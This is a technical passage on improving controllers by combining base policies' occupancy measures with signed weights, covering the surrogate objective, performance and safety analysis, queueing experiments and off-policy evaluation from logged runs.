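Only step 1 involves the environment. If the operator knows the transition probabilities of the base policies, even that step needs no runs. Banijamali and colleagues cite an algorithm that computes an occupancy measure in time proportional to the number of states. Without those probabilities, the operator runs the base policies or uses their old logs, then draws a pair in step 3 by picking one record at random.

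The slope estimate for weight *j* in step 4 is

$$g_j = J_j - H\, \frac{\mu_j(x,a)}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mu_i(x,a)} \quad \text{if } \xi_\theta(x,a) < 0,$$

and just $J_j$ otherwise. The denominator is the probability of drawing that pair in step 3. Dividing by it makes up for the fact that some pairs come up more often than others, so the estimate is correct on average. Its technical name is a subgradient, because the surrogate has kinks where its slope is not uniquely defined.

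Suppose the queue's weights on A and B have reached 3 and −2, with *H* = 10 and a step size of 0.01. Only the entry for running fast with a short queue is negative, and the algorithm draws that pair in 31.5 per cent of rounds. B visits it more often than A, so the correction shifts weight towards B, and after projection the weights are about 2.977 and −1.977. In the other rounds, the update reflects only A's lower loss and moves each weight outward by 0.001. The outward moves are more frequent, but the inward ones are more than 20 times as large, so on average the weights move back towards 2.6 and −1.6.

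The weights never settle exactly at 2.6 and −1.6, because each random draw moves them. Averaging over all rounds smooths out these movements. But the average also includes the early rounds, and the weights take about 2,100 rounds to reach these values from equal weights at 0.001 per round. The search therefore has to run for much longer than that, though each round takes only a little arithmetic.

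### Why the transition probabilities drop out

The surrogate comes from a more general method in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek, 2014), designed for controlling systems with too many states for ordinary linear programming. That method also searches weighted sums, but the designer can choose any functions of states and actions to sum. The result may not be a valid occupancy measure even if it has no negative entries. For example, it could have the agent spending half its time in a state that it almost never enters.

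Their surrogate therefore includes a second penalty for any mismatch in the sum between how much time the agent spends in each state and how often it arrives there. Calculating this mismatch requires the transition probabilities. To estimate its slope, the algorithm picks a state and looks up every state-action pair that could lead to it. This is practical in a game like Tetris, where each board has only a few possible predecessors, but an operator who can only run the system forwards has no list of these pairs.

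The second penalty is always zero for a weighted sum of the base policies' occupancy measures. Each occupancy measure satisfies the balance equation from the previous section. Multiplying each policy's equation by its weight and adding the results gives the same equation for the sum, because the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. The transition probabilities affect the result only through the occupancy measures. Estimated occupancy measures satisfy the equation only approximately, and a later section discusses the consequences.

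*Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) extends the general method from average to discounted costs. It describes the work of Banijamali and colleagues as a special case and suggests using the same approach to improve on existing controllers, whether hand-written rules or neural networks.

### What the performance theorem guarantees

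The main theorem assumes that costs depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. Let U(θ) be the total size of the negative entries, and set the penalty to *H* = 1/η, where η is a small number. After enough rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le \min_w J(\pi_w) + \min_\theta \Big[\sum_i \theta_i (J_i - J_*) + \Big(\frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{9}{1-\gamma}\Big) U(\theta)\Big] + O(\eta).$$

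Here $J_*$ is the cost of the best step-level mixture, so it equals the first term on the right. The last term is an error of order η, multiplied by constants that grow with *R*, with the number of base policies, and with 1/(1 − γ).

The bound looks like a comparison with the best step-level mixture, but $J_*$ cancels out. The weights add up to 1, so the sum in brackets equals the weighted cost minus $J_*$. Banijamali and colleagues do not write the result in this shorter form:

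$$J(\hat\pi) \le \min_\theta \Big[\sum_i \theta_i J_i + \Big(\frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{9}{1-\gamma}\Big) U(\theta)\Big] + O(\eta).$$

Putting all the weight on the lowest-cost base policy creates no negative entries, so the returned policy can be worse than that base policy by at most the error term. If other weights lower the cost without creating negative entries, the guarantee improves by the same amount.

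Banijamali and colleagues give a condition for this. Suppose that for any two base policies and any state-action pair, each policy's share of time there is at least λ/(1 + λ) times the other's. Then giving the lowest-cost policy a weight of 1 + λ and the highest-cost policy a weight of −λ creates no negative entries, and it reduces the cost below that of the lowest-cost policy by λ times the difference between the two policies' costs. The example with costs of 10 and 12 uses λ = 1.

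If one base policy sometimes takes an action that another never takes in the same state, λ is zero. But the condition is stricter than necessary. Only the policy with the negative weight can make an entry negative, so it is enough for the lowest-cost policy to visit every state-action pair that the highest-cost policy visits.

Even small negative entries weaken the bound considerably. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor in front of U(θ) is 100, so negative entries totaling 0.01 add 1 to the bound, which is the whole range of possible costs. The true loss can be much smaller than the bound. The theorem relies on a lemma that limits the total difference between the sum and the returned policy's real occupancy measure to 3U(θ)/(1 − γ). For 3A − 2B in the queue, this limit is 0.9, but the actual difference is about 0.12.

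The theorem also appears to understate the number of rounds. It gives a number proportional to 1/η², whereas the results in both papers by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues require one proportional to 1/η⁴ when the penalty is 1/η. A larger penalty makes each slope estimate noisier, and the standard error bound for this type of search also gives 1/η⁴. For η = 0.01, ignoring constants, this raises the number of rounds from ten thousand to a hundred million. The increase affects only computing time, because the rounds don't involve the real system.

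Choosing *H* is also difficult. In their 2018 preprint, Banijamali and colleagues derive a best value for η, but it depends on the total of the negative entries at the best weights, which nobody knows in advance. In their 2019 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues solve this for the general method by running the search with a range of penalties and picking one of the results, which takes only slightly more computation.

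### When the result is close to the best step-level mixture

A separate lemma connects the returned policy to the best step-level mixture. Let ε be the largest difference between any two base policies' state occupancy measures, adding up the absolute differences over all states. The lemma limits the difference between any base policy and any step-level mixture to

$$\|\nu_i - \nu_w\|_1 \le \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

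The proof compares one step of the mixture with one step of each base policy. The difference per step is at most (1 + γ)ε. Adding up its discounted effect over all later steps gives a bound of (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ), which is 19ε for γ = 0.9 and 199ε for γ = 0.99.

Two occupancy measures cannot differ by more than 2, so the lemma's bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 2. This happens at ε = 0.105 for γ = 0.9 and at ε = 0.010 for γ = 0.99. For the bound to be informative, any two base policies must therefore spend all but about 5 per cent of their time in the same states when γ = 0.9, and all but about half a per cent when γ = 0.99.

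The lemma's bound can be very loose. Controllers A and B spend 40 and 35 per cent of their time in the long state, so ε is 0.1. With γ = 0.8, the multiplier is 9, so the bound is 0.9. But every step-level mixture of A and B spends between 35 and 40 per cent of its time there, so it differs from either controller by at most 0.1.

The lemma also has a deeper limitation. If every step-level mixture visits nearly the same states as the base policies, and costs depend only on the state, then every mixture has nearly the same cost as the base policies. An operator could run the lowest-cost base policy, without any optimisation, and be just as close to the best mixture. Banijamali and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing their bound with the one for the lowest-cost base policy alone. The advantage they claim is the extra improvement from negative weights.

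When the base policies visit different states, the algorithm can miss most of the improvement that step-level mixing offers. In the three-vertex graph from the previous section, each base policy has a cost of 0.081, so the weighted cost is also 0.081 whatever the weights are. The best step-level mixture has half that cost. The policy after clipping is no better than the base policies, because only policy *a* visits vertex *a*, so an agent that goes there always continues with policy *a* and incurs the cost. The same is true of the other vertices. The algorithm can be efficient even though finding the best step-level mixture is NP-hard, because it doesn't find that mixture on graphs like these.

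### Whether the returned policy is safe

Banijamali and colleagues give no safety guarantee for the returned policy, but much about its safety follows from their construction.

Negative weights can increase a hazard in the same way that they reduce a cost. Suppose the policy with a cost of 10 spends 1.0 per cent of its time in a hazardous state, and the policy with a cost of 12 spends only 0.2 per cent there because it takes more precautions. Weights of 2 and −1 lower the cost to 8 but raise the hazard to 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 per cent, which exceeds a 1 per cent limit that both base policies meet.

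The queue has the same problem. A keeps the queue long for 40 per cent of the time and B for 35 per cent, so both meet a budget of 40 per cent. The lower-cost combination 2A − B keeps it long for 45 per cent, which is over budget. The search lowers the cost by running the machine more slowly, so the queue is long more often.

This increase is limited as long as no entry is negative. Negative weights can only reduce the hazard, so the hazard is at most the sum of the positive weights times the highest hazard among the base policies. With weights of 2 and −1, the hazard is at most twice the highest base hazard, which may be acceptable for a minor fault but not for a fatal one.

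If the higher-cost policy is also the more hazardous one, giving it a negative weight reduces the combined hazard rate. With the two hazard rates swapped, weights of 2 and −1 would give a hazard rate of 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.6 per cent, which is impossible. At least one occupancy entry for the hazardous state must then be negative, and the method has to clip it.

Clipping can also be dangerous in states without a positive entry, because the returned policy chooses among all actions at random there. Suppose the lower-cost policy ends up in a certain state through bad luck 1 per cent of the time, the higher-cost policy does so 5 per cent of the time, and both always brake there. With weights of 2 and −1, the entry for braking is −3 per cent and the entries for all other actions are zero, so the returned policy may take an action that neither base policy takes there. That action may lead to a state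 that no base policy has visited, where every entry is zero and the policy again acts at random.

The operator can remove this danger by having the new policy, in any state without a positive entry, follow a base policy that visits that state when it runs alone. A base policy that doesn't visit the state may be unsafe there. In the corridor from the second section, for example, the policy that always goes right never visits the state one step to the left of the start, and following it there would crash the robot.

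With this repair, the new policy starts where the base policies start and takes an action only if some base policy reaches the same state and takes that action there. That base policy can then also reach every state that might come next. Applying this argument at each step shows that some base policy can reach any state the new policy can reach. A forbidden state that has probability exactly zero under every base policy therefore also has probability zero under the new policy.

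A step-level mixture lacks this protection and can crash in the corridor, where a signed occupancy mixture never does. But the signed mixture is protected only if the state again includes everything relevant to safety and the base policies have exactly zero probability of meeting a hazard. A hazard that they meet once in a million steps can become more frequent under the signed mixture.

### Adding a limit on the safety cost

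An operator who can measure the safety cost can add a limit to the search. If $D_i$ is the safety cost of base policy *i* and *b* is the budget, the condition is

$$\sum_i \theta_i D_i \le b.$$

This limit is linear in the weights, so the problem stays convex and only the projection changes. If every base policy is within the budget, some weights satisfy the limit. Banijamali and colleagues do not include such a limit, but the only extra data it needs is one more average for each base policy.

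In the queue example, if occupancy of the long state is limited to 42 per cent, weights of 1.4 and −0.4 are allowed and give a cost of 7.32. If the limit is 40 per cent, the lowest-cost choice is controller A alone. Most of the cost reduction from negative weights in this example came from letting the queue grow longer.

The limit is exact only when nothing is clipped. For 3A − 2B, the weighted sum puts the share of fast running at zero, but the actual controller runs fast 5.8 per cent of the time, so the limit would have failed if fast running were the hazard. The lemma on clipping shows that the true value of a safety cost between 0 and 1 exceeds the weighted sum by at most 3U(θ)/(1 − γ), so the operator can subtract this amount from the budget as a margin. With γ = 0.9, however, negative entries adding up to 0.00033 would use up an entire budget of 1 per cent. Ruling out negative entries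 altogether is better, and ordinary linear programming can do this if there are not too many state-action pairs.

The limit also covers only the hazards that the operator measures. Lindner and colleagues proved that when the safety costs are unknown, only averages of safe demonstrations can be guaranteed safe. A policy improved by using negative weights lies outside those averages, so the operator needs to know which hazards to measure.

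### Replacing the fixed penalty

In *On Sample Complexity of Projection-Free Primal-Dual Methods for Learning Mixture Policies* (2019), Badiei Khuzani, Vasudevan and colleagues search the same signed occupancy mixtures without a fixed penalty. They argue that the penalty method is sensitive to the choice of *H* and can leave large negative entries.

The paper's algorithm gives every state-action pair its own penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier. During the search, it adjusts the weights to lower the total of cost and penalties, and adjusts the penalties to raise that total. A pair's penalty should therefore rise while its entry is negative and fall back towards zero while the entry is positive. The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but the objective requires this direction. Methods that adjust weights and penalties together are called primal-dual.

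The second change keeps the weights within the limit *R* without having to push them back. The algorithm measures the distance between sets of weights with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance, chosen so that its slope becomes infinite as the weights approach the limit. An explicit formula makes the weights add up to 1.

Badiei Khuzani and colleagues prove that the negative entries shrink to zero as the number of rounds increases. The returned policy's cost comes within any chosen ε of the best cost achievable without negative entries. The number of rounds this takes grows with the number of state-action pairs and is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, and going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many.

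The proof assumes that every policy visits every state, and that the share of time it spends in each doesn't vary too much. This rules out the systems for which restricting an agent to safe policies matters most. If a crash is one of the states, the assumption implies that the base policies crash too. It also excludes states from which the agent can't return. The penalty method's theorem for discounted costs doesn't require this assumption.

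Badiei Khuzani and colleagues compared the primal-dual and penalty methods on a simulated queue with room for 100 jobs and four service rates. One base policy chose among the rates with equal probability, and the other slightly favoured the two lower ones. Over 20 trials of 1,000 rounds each, the primal-dual method reached a lower cost, and its results varied less from trial to trial. But both methods used the same step size, and they don't report the value of the penalty *H*, so a well-tuned penalty method might have done better.

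They also report that each round of their method takes much less computation. This is partly because they used a general-purpose optimisation program for the penalty method's projection. A short formula could compute the same projection by shifting all the weights equally until they add up to 1 and then, if they exceed the limit *R*, moving them towards equal weights until they meet it. The primal-dual method updates the penalties of all state-action pairs in every round, while the penalty method looks up only one pair. This makes little difference with 100 queue lengths and four rates, but it would add a lot of computation with millions of states.

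The primal-dual method uses the same clipping rule to turn its weights into a policy, including the random choice in states without a positive entry. It also lacks a safety limit, so an operator would need to make the same repair and add the same condition. The added limit becomes more accurate as the method's negative entries shrink.

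## What the queueing experiments showed

Banijamali and colleagues tested signed occupancy mixtures on three simulated queueing systems. These are variants of problems that de Farias and Van Roy (2003) studied in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. All costs are long-run averages per time step.

| System | Base policies | Best base policy | Best step-level mixture found | Signed occupancy mixture |
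|---|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 2 | 777.36 | 777.36 | about 447 |
| Four queues | 5 | 13.65 | 13.65 | 13.00 |
| Eight queues | 3 | 21.78 | 19.14 | 20.59 |

The signed mixture beat every base policy in all three systems. It also beat step-level mixing in the first two, but in the third it improved less than half as much as step-level mixing did.

### One queue

The first system is a queue with room for 99 jobs. At each time step, the controller sets the service rate, which is the probability that a job leaves in that step, to 0.1625, 0.325, 0.4875 or 0.65. The penalty for each step is *x*² + 2500*a*², where *x* is the number of jobs waiting and *a* is the service rate.

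Neither base policy depends on the queue length. The first chooses between the two highest rates with equal probability. The second uses the rate 0.325 for 10 per cent of steps and each of the two highest rates for 45 per cent. Banijamali and colleagues say in their 2018 preprint that they deliberately chose similar policies so that the occupancy measures would overlap.

The first policy has a cost of 831.91 and the second 777.36. The paper doesn't give the arrival rate, but a rate of 0.35 reproduces both figures. At that rate, about 99 per cent of each policy's cost comes from service and the rest from waiting jobs, so both policies run the machine much too fast.

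The cost of a step-level mixture rises steadily with the weight on the first policy, so the best mixture is the second policy alone. Banijamali and colleagues then also allowed negative weights on the action probabilities. The best weights, −5.49 on the first policy and 6.49 on the second, still give a valid rule, with a cost of 533.60. It uses the rate 0.325 for 65 per cent of steps and each of the two higher rates for about 17.5 per cent.

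Negative weights on the occupancy measures lowered the cost further, to about 447. With an arrival rate of 0.35, weights of −10 and 11 give this figure. The resulting policy depends on the queue length:

| Jobs in the queue | Chance of using one of the two highest rates |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 83% |

This happens because the second policy is slightly slower, so its queue is long more often and empty less often (35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.5 per cent under the first policy). The combined entry for an empty queue and the rate 0.4875 is therefore 11 × 0.357 × 0.45 − 10 × 0.385 × 0.5 = −0.16. The entry for the rate 0.65 is also negative, so clipping removes both and leaves only the rate 0.325.

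With five jobs waiting, the shares are 3.4 per cent for the first policy and 3.9 per cent for the second. The entries for the two highest rates are now positive, so the policy sometimes uses those rates.

A step-level mixture can't produce this behavior, because it ignores the queue length whenever its base policies do. Even the best rule that ignores queue length and picks among the four rates with fixed probabilities has a cost of about 510. Most of the gap between 533.60 and 447 therefore comes from adapting the rate to the queue.

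The example also shows how restricting the controller to mixtures of the base policies limits improvement. When the queue is empty, the service rate has no effect on it, so the controller should choose the lowest-cost rate, 0.1625. Neither base policy ever uses that rate, so no mixture of them can use it. Using it only when the queue is empty would lower the cost from 447 to about 420.

Banijamali and colleagues found the figure of 447 by calculating the true cost for a range of weights. The result shows that some signed mixture is a much better policy than the base policies, but it doesn't show whether minimising the surrogate would find it.

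### Four queues

In the second system, jobs pass through two of four queues before they leave. One server handles queues 1 and 4, the other handles queues 2 and 3, and each server can work on only one queue at a time. Each queue has room for nine jobs, so there are 10,000 states. The cost is the total number of jobs in the system.

Each base policy has two settings, the probability that server 1 works on the longer of its queues and the corresponding probability for server 2.

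| Server 1 | Server 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 17.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 13.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 14.33 |

Costs fall as server 1's probability decreases and server 2's increases. The fourth policy already has the lowest probability for server 1 and the highest for server 2. A step-level mixture averages the policies' probabilities, so mixing in other policies could only move away from that combination. Banijamali and colleagues' search over step-level mixtures put all the weight on the fourth policy.

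Negative weights can extend the trend beyond the fourth policy. The offline method gave the fourth policy a weight of 1.54 and the second, which was the worst, a weight of −1.28. The resulting mixture had a cost of 13.00, about 5 per cent lower than that of the best base policy.

Another search over the same occupancy weights used the true cost of each policy instead of the surrogate. It reached 12.84, so the surrogate search obtained about 80 per cent of the improvement.

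The base policies' costs suggest a simpler alternative, which is to vet one more policy with a lower setting for server 1, such as 0.5 and 0.9. Banijamali and colleagues don't report trying this, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires combining occupancy measures.

### Eight queues

The third system has eight queues, three servers and two streams of jobs. The queues have no maximum length, so the number of states is infinite. Banijamali and colleagues estimated the cost of each base policy by simulating it for ten million steps, starting from an empty system.

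Each base policy favours one server. That server works on its longest queue with probability 0.8, and the other two servers work on theirs with probability 0.5. The three policies have losses of 21.78, 22.47 and 22.98.

Step-level mixing does help here. The live search, which evaluated each mixture by running it, found weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. With these weights, each server works on its longest queue with a probability of about 0.6 on average. The cost fell to 19.14, which is 12 per cent below that of the best base policy. No base policy had the best setting for all three servers, so averaging the policies could improve on each of them.

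The offline method returned weights of 1.12, −0.11 and −0.01, which is close to using the first policy alone. The resulting cost was 20.59, a reduction of 1.19, which is about 45 per cent of the 2.64 reduction that the live search achieved. As in the earlier three-vertex graph, much of the benefit comes from switching between policies, which the offline method can miss.

The base policies were also a weak starting point. When only one of a server's queues has jobs, they serve that queue with probability 0.5 or 0.8 and otherwise leave the server idle. An engineer could probably improve on them without any optimisation by never leaving a server idle while it has work, but the paper doesn't compare its results with such a rule.

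### How much interaction each method needed

In the eight-queue system, the live search evaluated four mixtures in each of 200 rounds, which took about 800 long runs of unvetted policies. The offline method needed three long runs, one for each base policy.

If every run lasts ten million steps, the live search takes eight billion steps and the offline method 30 million, a ratio of about 267 to 1. The preprint reports the same final cost but has the live search converging after 50 rounds. With four mixtures per round, that would be 200 runs and a ratio of 67 to 1.

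Banijamali and colleagues claim that their method takes less than a thousandth as long as the live search in both larger systems. The run counts don't support this for eight queues, since three runs are nearly four thousandths of 800.

For four queues, the claim is based on a count of matrix calculations. The model was fully known, so a computer could calculate the cost of any policy without simulating it. The search over step-level mixtures needed 8 × 200 = 1,600 such calculations, and the paper counts only one for the offline method, to evaluate the final policy. Computing the occupancy measures of the five base policies the same way would add five more. With six calculations, the reduction is still large, but it is again a factor of about 267 rather than 1,600.

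The offline method's three runs use only trusted policies, but the operator can't learn from those runs alone that the new policy's cost is 20.59. That requires running or simulating the new policy, and the first run in a real system would be a trial of an unvetted policy.

### The surrogate and the actual cost

The weighted cost in the surrogate is guaranteed to equal the new policy's actual cost only if nothing is clipped and the occupancy measures are exact. Readers can compare the two costs using the published weights.

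| System and weights | Weighted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| One queue, weights −10 and 11 | 232 | 447 |
| Four queues, offline method | 8.99 | 13.00 |
| Four queues, search on true costs | 9.83 | 12.84 |
| Eight queues, offline method | 21.69 | 20.59 |

With four queues, the weighted cost implies a reduction of 4.67 from the best base policy's cost, but the actual reduction was only 0.65. The occupancy measures in this system could be computed exactly, so the gap must come from clipping. The offline method's weights also have a lower weighted cost than those from the search on true costs, yet they produce a slightly worse policy. Adding the penalty term might correct this ranking, but Banijamali and colleagues don't report its size or the value of *H* they used.

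With eight queues, the error is in the opposite direction, and the policy's cost is 1.10 lower than its weighted cost. The reported uncertainty in the base policies' costs is at most 0.16, which is too small to explain the difference. Clipping may have helped by chance. The estimated occupancy measures may also have contributed, because even ten million steps leave most combinations of eight queue lengths rarely or never visited. In those states, the new policy may repeat an action recorded only once, or choose at random.

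The paper doesn't discuss either gap. An operator who saw only the surrogate would have expected far too much from the four-queue policy and too little from the eight-queue one, so operators still need to evaluate the resulting policy.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2014, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reported the relationship more fully, plotting the weighted cost, the constraint violations and the actual cost separately as the search progressed. They ran the more general method on the same four-queue network with larger queues, giving the network about a million states. They combined 372 functions of states and actions rather than base policies alone. Two of these were the occupancy measures of standard rules, one that serves the longer queue and one that gives priority to jobs on their second stage.

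The actual cost fell as the search minimised the surrogate, ending below that of both standard rules but slightly above that of the solution de Farias and Van Roy had found with a different method. The surrogate was a useful guide in that experiment, but showing this required a separate evaluation of the policies.

### Hazards that the experiments did not measure

None of the three experiments includes a safety cost or a safety budget, and none checks the final policy for hazards. That check is easy to do for the one-queue system with an arrival rate of 0.35. Suppose ten or more waiting jobs count as a hazard. This happens 0.8 per cent of the time under the first base policy and 1.2 per cent under the second, but about 5 per cent under the signed mixture with a cost of 447. If the limit were 2 per cent, both base policies would meet it but the improved policy would not.

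In the four-queue system, a policy may be able to lower its cost by turning jobs away, because the cost counts only the jobs in the system. In the 2014 version, a job that arrives at a full queue is lost, and the 2019 simulation may work the same way. Banijamali and colleagues don't report how many jobs each policy loses.

All the systems are simulated, and each has two to five base policies that differ only in a few probabilities. This makes overlap more likely than it would be for, say, controllers that different engineering teams designed separately. The paper's main theorem doesn't cover the largest improvement, which was in the one-queue system, because the cost there depends on the action.

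There is no known replication of these experiments or application of the method to a real system. A January 2019 companion paper by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cites the method but only repeats the 2014 test. The closest to an outside test is the comparison by Badiei Khuzani and colleagues in the previous section, which also used a simulated queue.

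## What data from the base policies can and cannot show

The queueing experiments ran in simulators, which can produce as many runs as a researcher wants. The operator of a real system has a limited number of records of what the base policies did. More records make the estimated occupancy measures and costs more accurate, but they can't show what happens after an action that no base policy takes.

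### Fresh runs and old logs

To estimate an occupancy measure from fresh runs, the operator starts the system as usual and lets one base policy control it. Each visit to a state-action pair at time *t* adds (1 − γ)γ^t to that pair's total for the run, and the operator averages these totals over all runs. With γ = 0.9, a run can end after 44 steps, because all later steps together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight. Alternatively, the operator can end the run after each step with probability 1 − γ and keep only the last pair. That pair is an exact random draw from the occupancy measure, which each round of Banijamali and colleagues' search requires.

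Old logs are cheaper than collecting new data and create no new risk, but Shao warns that they may have hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, airlines raise ticket prices in the holiday season, when more people want to fly. If the logs don't record the season, a program trained on them may wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales.

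A base policy that chose every action by a known rule from the recorded state avoids confounding by unrecorded factors, because nothing else could have influenced its choices. Logs of human decisions can be misleading. If a technician slows a machine whenever it sounds faulty, and the sound isn't recorded, the logs will link slow running with breakdowns. Shao studies one remedy, an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the action. For airlines, fuel prices can serve as an instrumental variable, since they change ticket prices but not the demand for flights. Where no such variable exists, fresh runs are safer evidence.

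### How many runs the estimates need

Lindner and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough for their method, which searches for safe policies among weighted averages of safe demonstrations. Suppose there are *k* demonstrated policies, *d* features and *n* safety constraints. The operator wants the policies in the estimated safe set to exceed their budgets by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the theorem, this requires

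$$N > \frac{d\,\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

runs of each policy. With 10 features, 5 policies, one constraint, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is about 23,000 runs per policy, or 115,000 in total. The theorem uses total discounted cost, which can reach 10 here, so an error of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the maximum.

The printed proof appears to leave out a square when it applies a standard inequality. If each step's safety cost lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, gives

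$$N > \frac{\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The two formulas agree in this example only because *d* equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the theorem requires about 230,000 runs per policy and the second formula 2.3 million. Much of this increase comes from keeping the error at 0.1 while the maximum cost rises to 100. For an error of 1 per cent of the maximum, the second formula gives 23,000 runs at any discount factor.

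Signed occupancy mixtures need more data because their weights multiply the errors. With the weights of −10 and 11 from the one-queue experiment, the error in the weighted cost can be 21 times the error in each base policy's cost. Reducing it to the level of the base policies' errors would take 441 times as many runs.

Estimated occupancy measures also satisfy the balance equation only approximately. For example, the records may show the agent spending 2 per cent of its time in a state but contain only enough arrivals to explain 1.5 per cent. The weighted cost can then differ from the new policy's actual cost even if no entry is negative, and the search does not penalise this mismatch. If the mismatches in all states add up to *e*, the combined measure can differ from the policy's true occupancy measure by up to *e*/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a total mismatch of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.1.

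### Actions missing from the logs

In the corridor from the second section, one base policy always goes left and the other always goes right, so the logs contain no change of direction. The logs would be identical in a second corridor where a robot that turns round finds a shortcut instead of crashing. Any estimator would therefore give the same estimate of the result of turning round in both corridors, and it would be wrong about at least one. More runs of the base policies would not help, because they would not include a turn either.

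Logs cover a new policy if every state-action pair it might visit has a positive probability in the logs. Coverage is weaker than the overlap lemma's condition that all the base policies visit nearly the same states, because different base policies can cover different parts of the new policy's behavior. With the repair for states without a positive entry, a signed occupancy mixture is always covered, but a step-level mixture may not be.

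Coverage alone doesn't make an estimate accurate. If the base policies take an action once in 100,000 steps, the logs may contain a single record of it.

### Weighting whole runs

Thomas and colleagues use importance weighting to estimate a new policy's cost from logged runs. For each action in a run, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that produced the run, then multiply these ratios to get the run's weight. The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

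Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes action 1. Each step where the logged run took action 1 multiplies the run's weight by 2, and any other step makes the weight zero. A run that matches the new policy for 20 steps has a weight of 2^20, or about one million, and only about one logged run in a million matches. With 100,000 logged runs, there is a 91 per cent chance that none matches and the estimated cost is zero. If one matches, the estimate is about ten times too high.

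Runs missing from the logs are dangerous when a program searches many candidate policies for the lowest estimated cost. The program will favour policies whose runs are missing, because their estimated cost is zero.

Long runs make it hard to evaluate one policy from another's logs, even when the two policies are similar. In the two-state queue, controller A runs the machine fast 40 per cent of the time and controller B 60 per cent. If the operator uses A's logs to evaluate B, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 7/6 at every step, reaching about 22 after 20 steps and about five million after 100. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of logged runs by this average gives the number of direct runs of B that would be equally informative.

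The operator can reduce the noise by weighting each cost only by the ratios up to its own step. With γ = 0.8, discounting then multiplies the squared noise by 0.64 per step, which more than offsets the growth by a factor of 7/6. In the coin-toss example, however, the squared weight doubles at every step, so the noise still grows.

### Logs from several policies

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) studies how to combine the logs of several policies when each decision does not affect later ones, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. In its example, each of two kinds of input has one action that earns 10 and another that earns 1. The new policy picks the better action 80 per cent of the time. The two logged policies picked it 20 and 90 per cent of the time, and the operator has one record from each.

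The simplest estimator multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the new policy chooses the better action 80 per cent of the time and a base policy chose it 20 per cent of the time, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a reward of 10 counts as 40. Such records make the estimate so noisy that discarding that base policy's data improves it.

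| Estimator | Variance |
|---|---|
| Simplest, both records | 64.27 |
| Balanced, both records | 12.43 |
| Simplest, only the record from the 90 per cent policy | 4.27 |
| Weighted, both records | 4.19 |

The balanced estimator divides by the average of the logged policies' probabilities, here 0.55 for the better action. The weighted estimator keeps the original ratios but weights each policy's records by their reliability, here 2 and 98 per cent. The operator has to estimate that reliability from the data. The weighted estimator also requires every logged policy to cover the new one, while the balanced estimator needs only the pooled logs to cover it. In experiments with classification data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the weighted estimator did better when the logged policies were very different and the balanced one did better when they were similar.

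Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator that is at least as accurate as both in large samples. It combines the balanced weights with a model *q* that predicts the reward of each action:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[q(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\bar\pi(a_i|x_i)}\big(r_i - q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average logged policy and $q(x_i,\pi)$ is the predicted reward of the new policy π for input $x_i$. The remaining part corrects the prediction by the model's error on the recorded action. With a perfect model, the variance in the example above would be zero, because the rewards contain no noise and the new policy earns 8.2 on average for either kind of input.

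In practice, the operator has to learn the model from the logs. To keep the estimate unbiased, Kallus and colleagues fit the model on one part of the data and apply it to the rest. They prove that if the model becomes accurate as data accumulate, the estimator reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples. Knowing which policy produced each record does not lower this minimum. They also extend the pooling result to systems that run indefinitely.

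For an operator who can still collect data, *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) proposes next running the base policy that most reduces the estimated variance per unit of cost. Suppose a run of policy 1 costs 1 and contains a needed action 1 per cent of the time, while a run of policy 2 costs 5 and contains it half the time. Policy 2 then provides ten times as many runs with that action for the same money.

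Biswas and Zhu prove that their rule for dividing the data budget among policies converges to the best proportions, as long as the best combination of the available policies covers every policy the operator wants to evaluate. The rule outperformed standard methods in simulations and in a test based on data from an HIV drug trial, and it remained accurate when data collection stopped early. Like the work of Agarwal and colleagues, the analysis covers only single decisions.

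### Weighting state-action pairs

For longer runs, an estimator can weight state-action pairs instead of whole runs. If $\mu_{\text{log}}$ is the occupancy measure of the pooled logs, the new policy's cost is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} \mu_{\text{log}}(x,a)\,\frac{\mu_\pi(x,a)}{\mu_{\text{log}}(x,a)}\,c(x,a).$$

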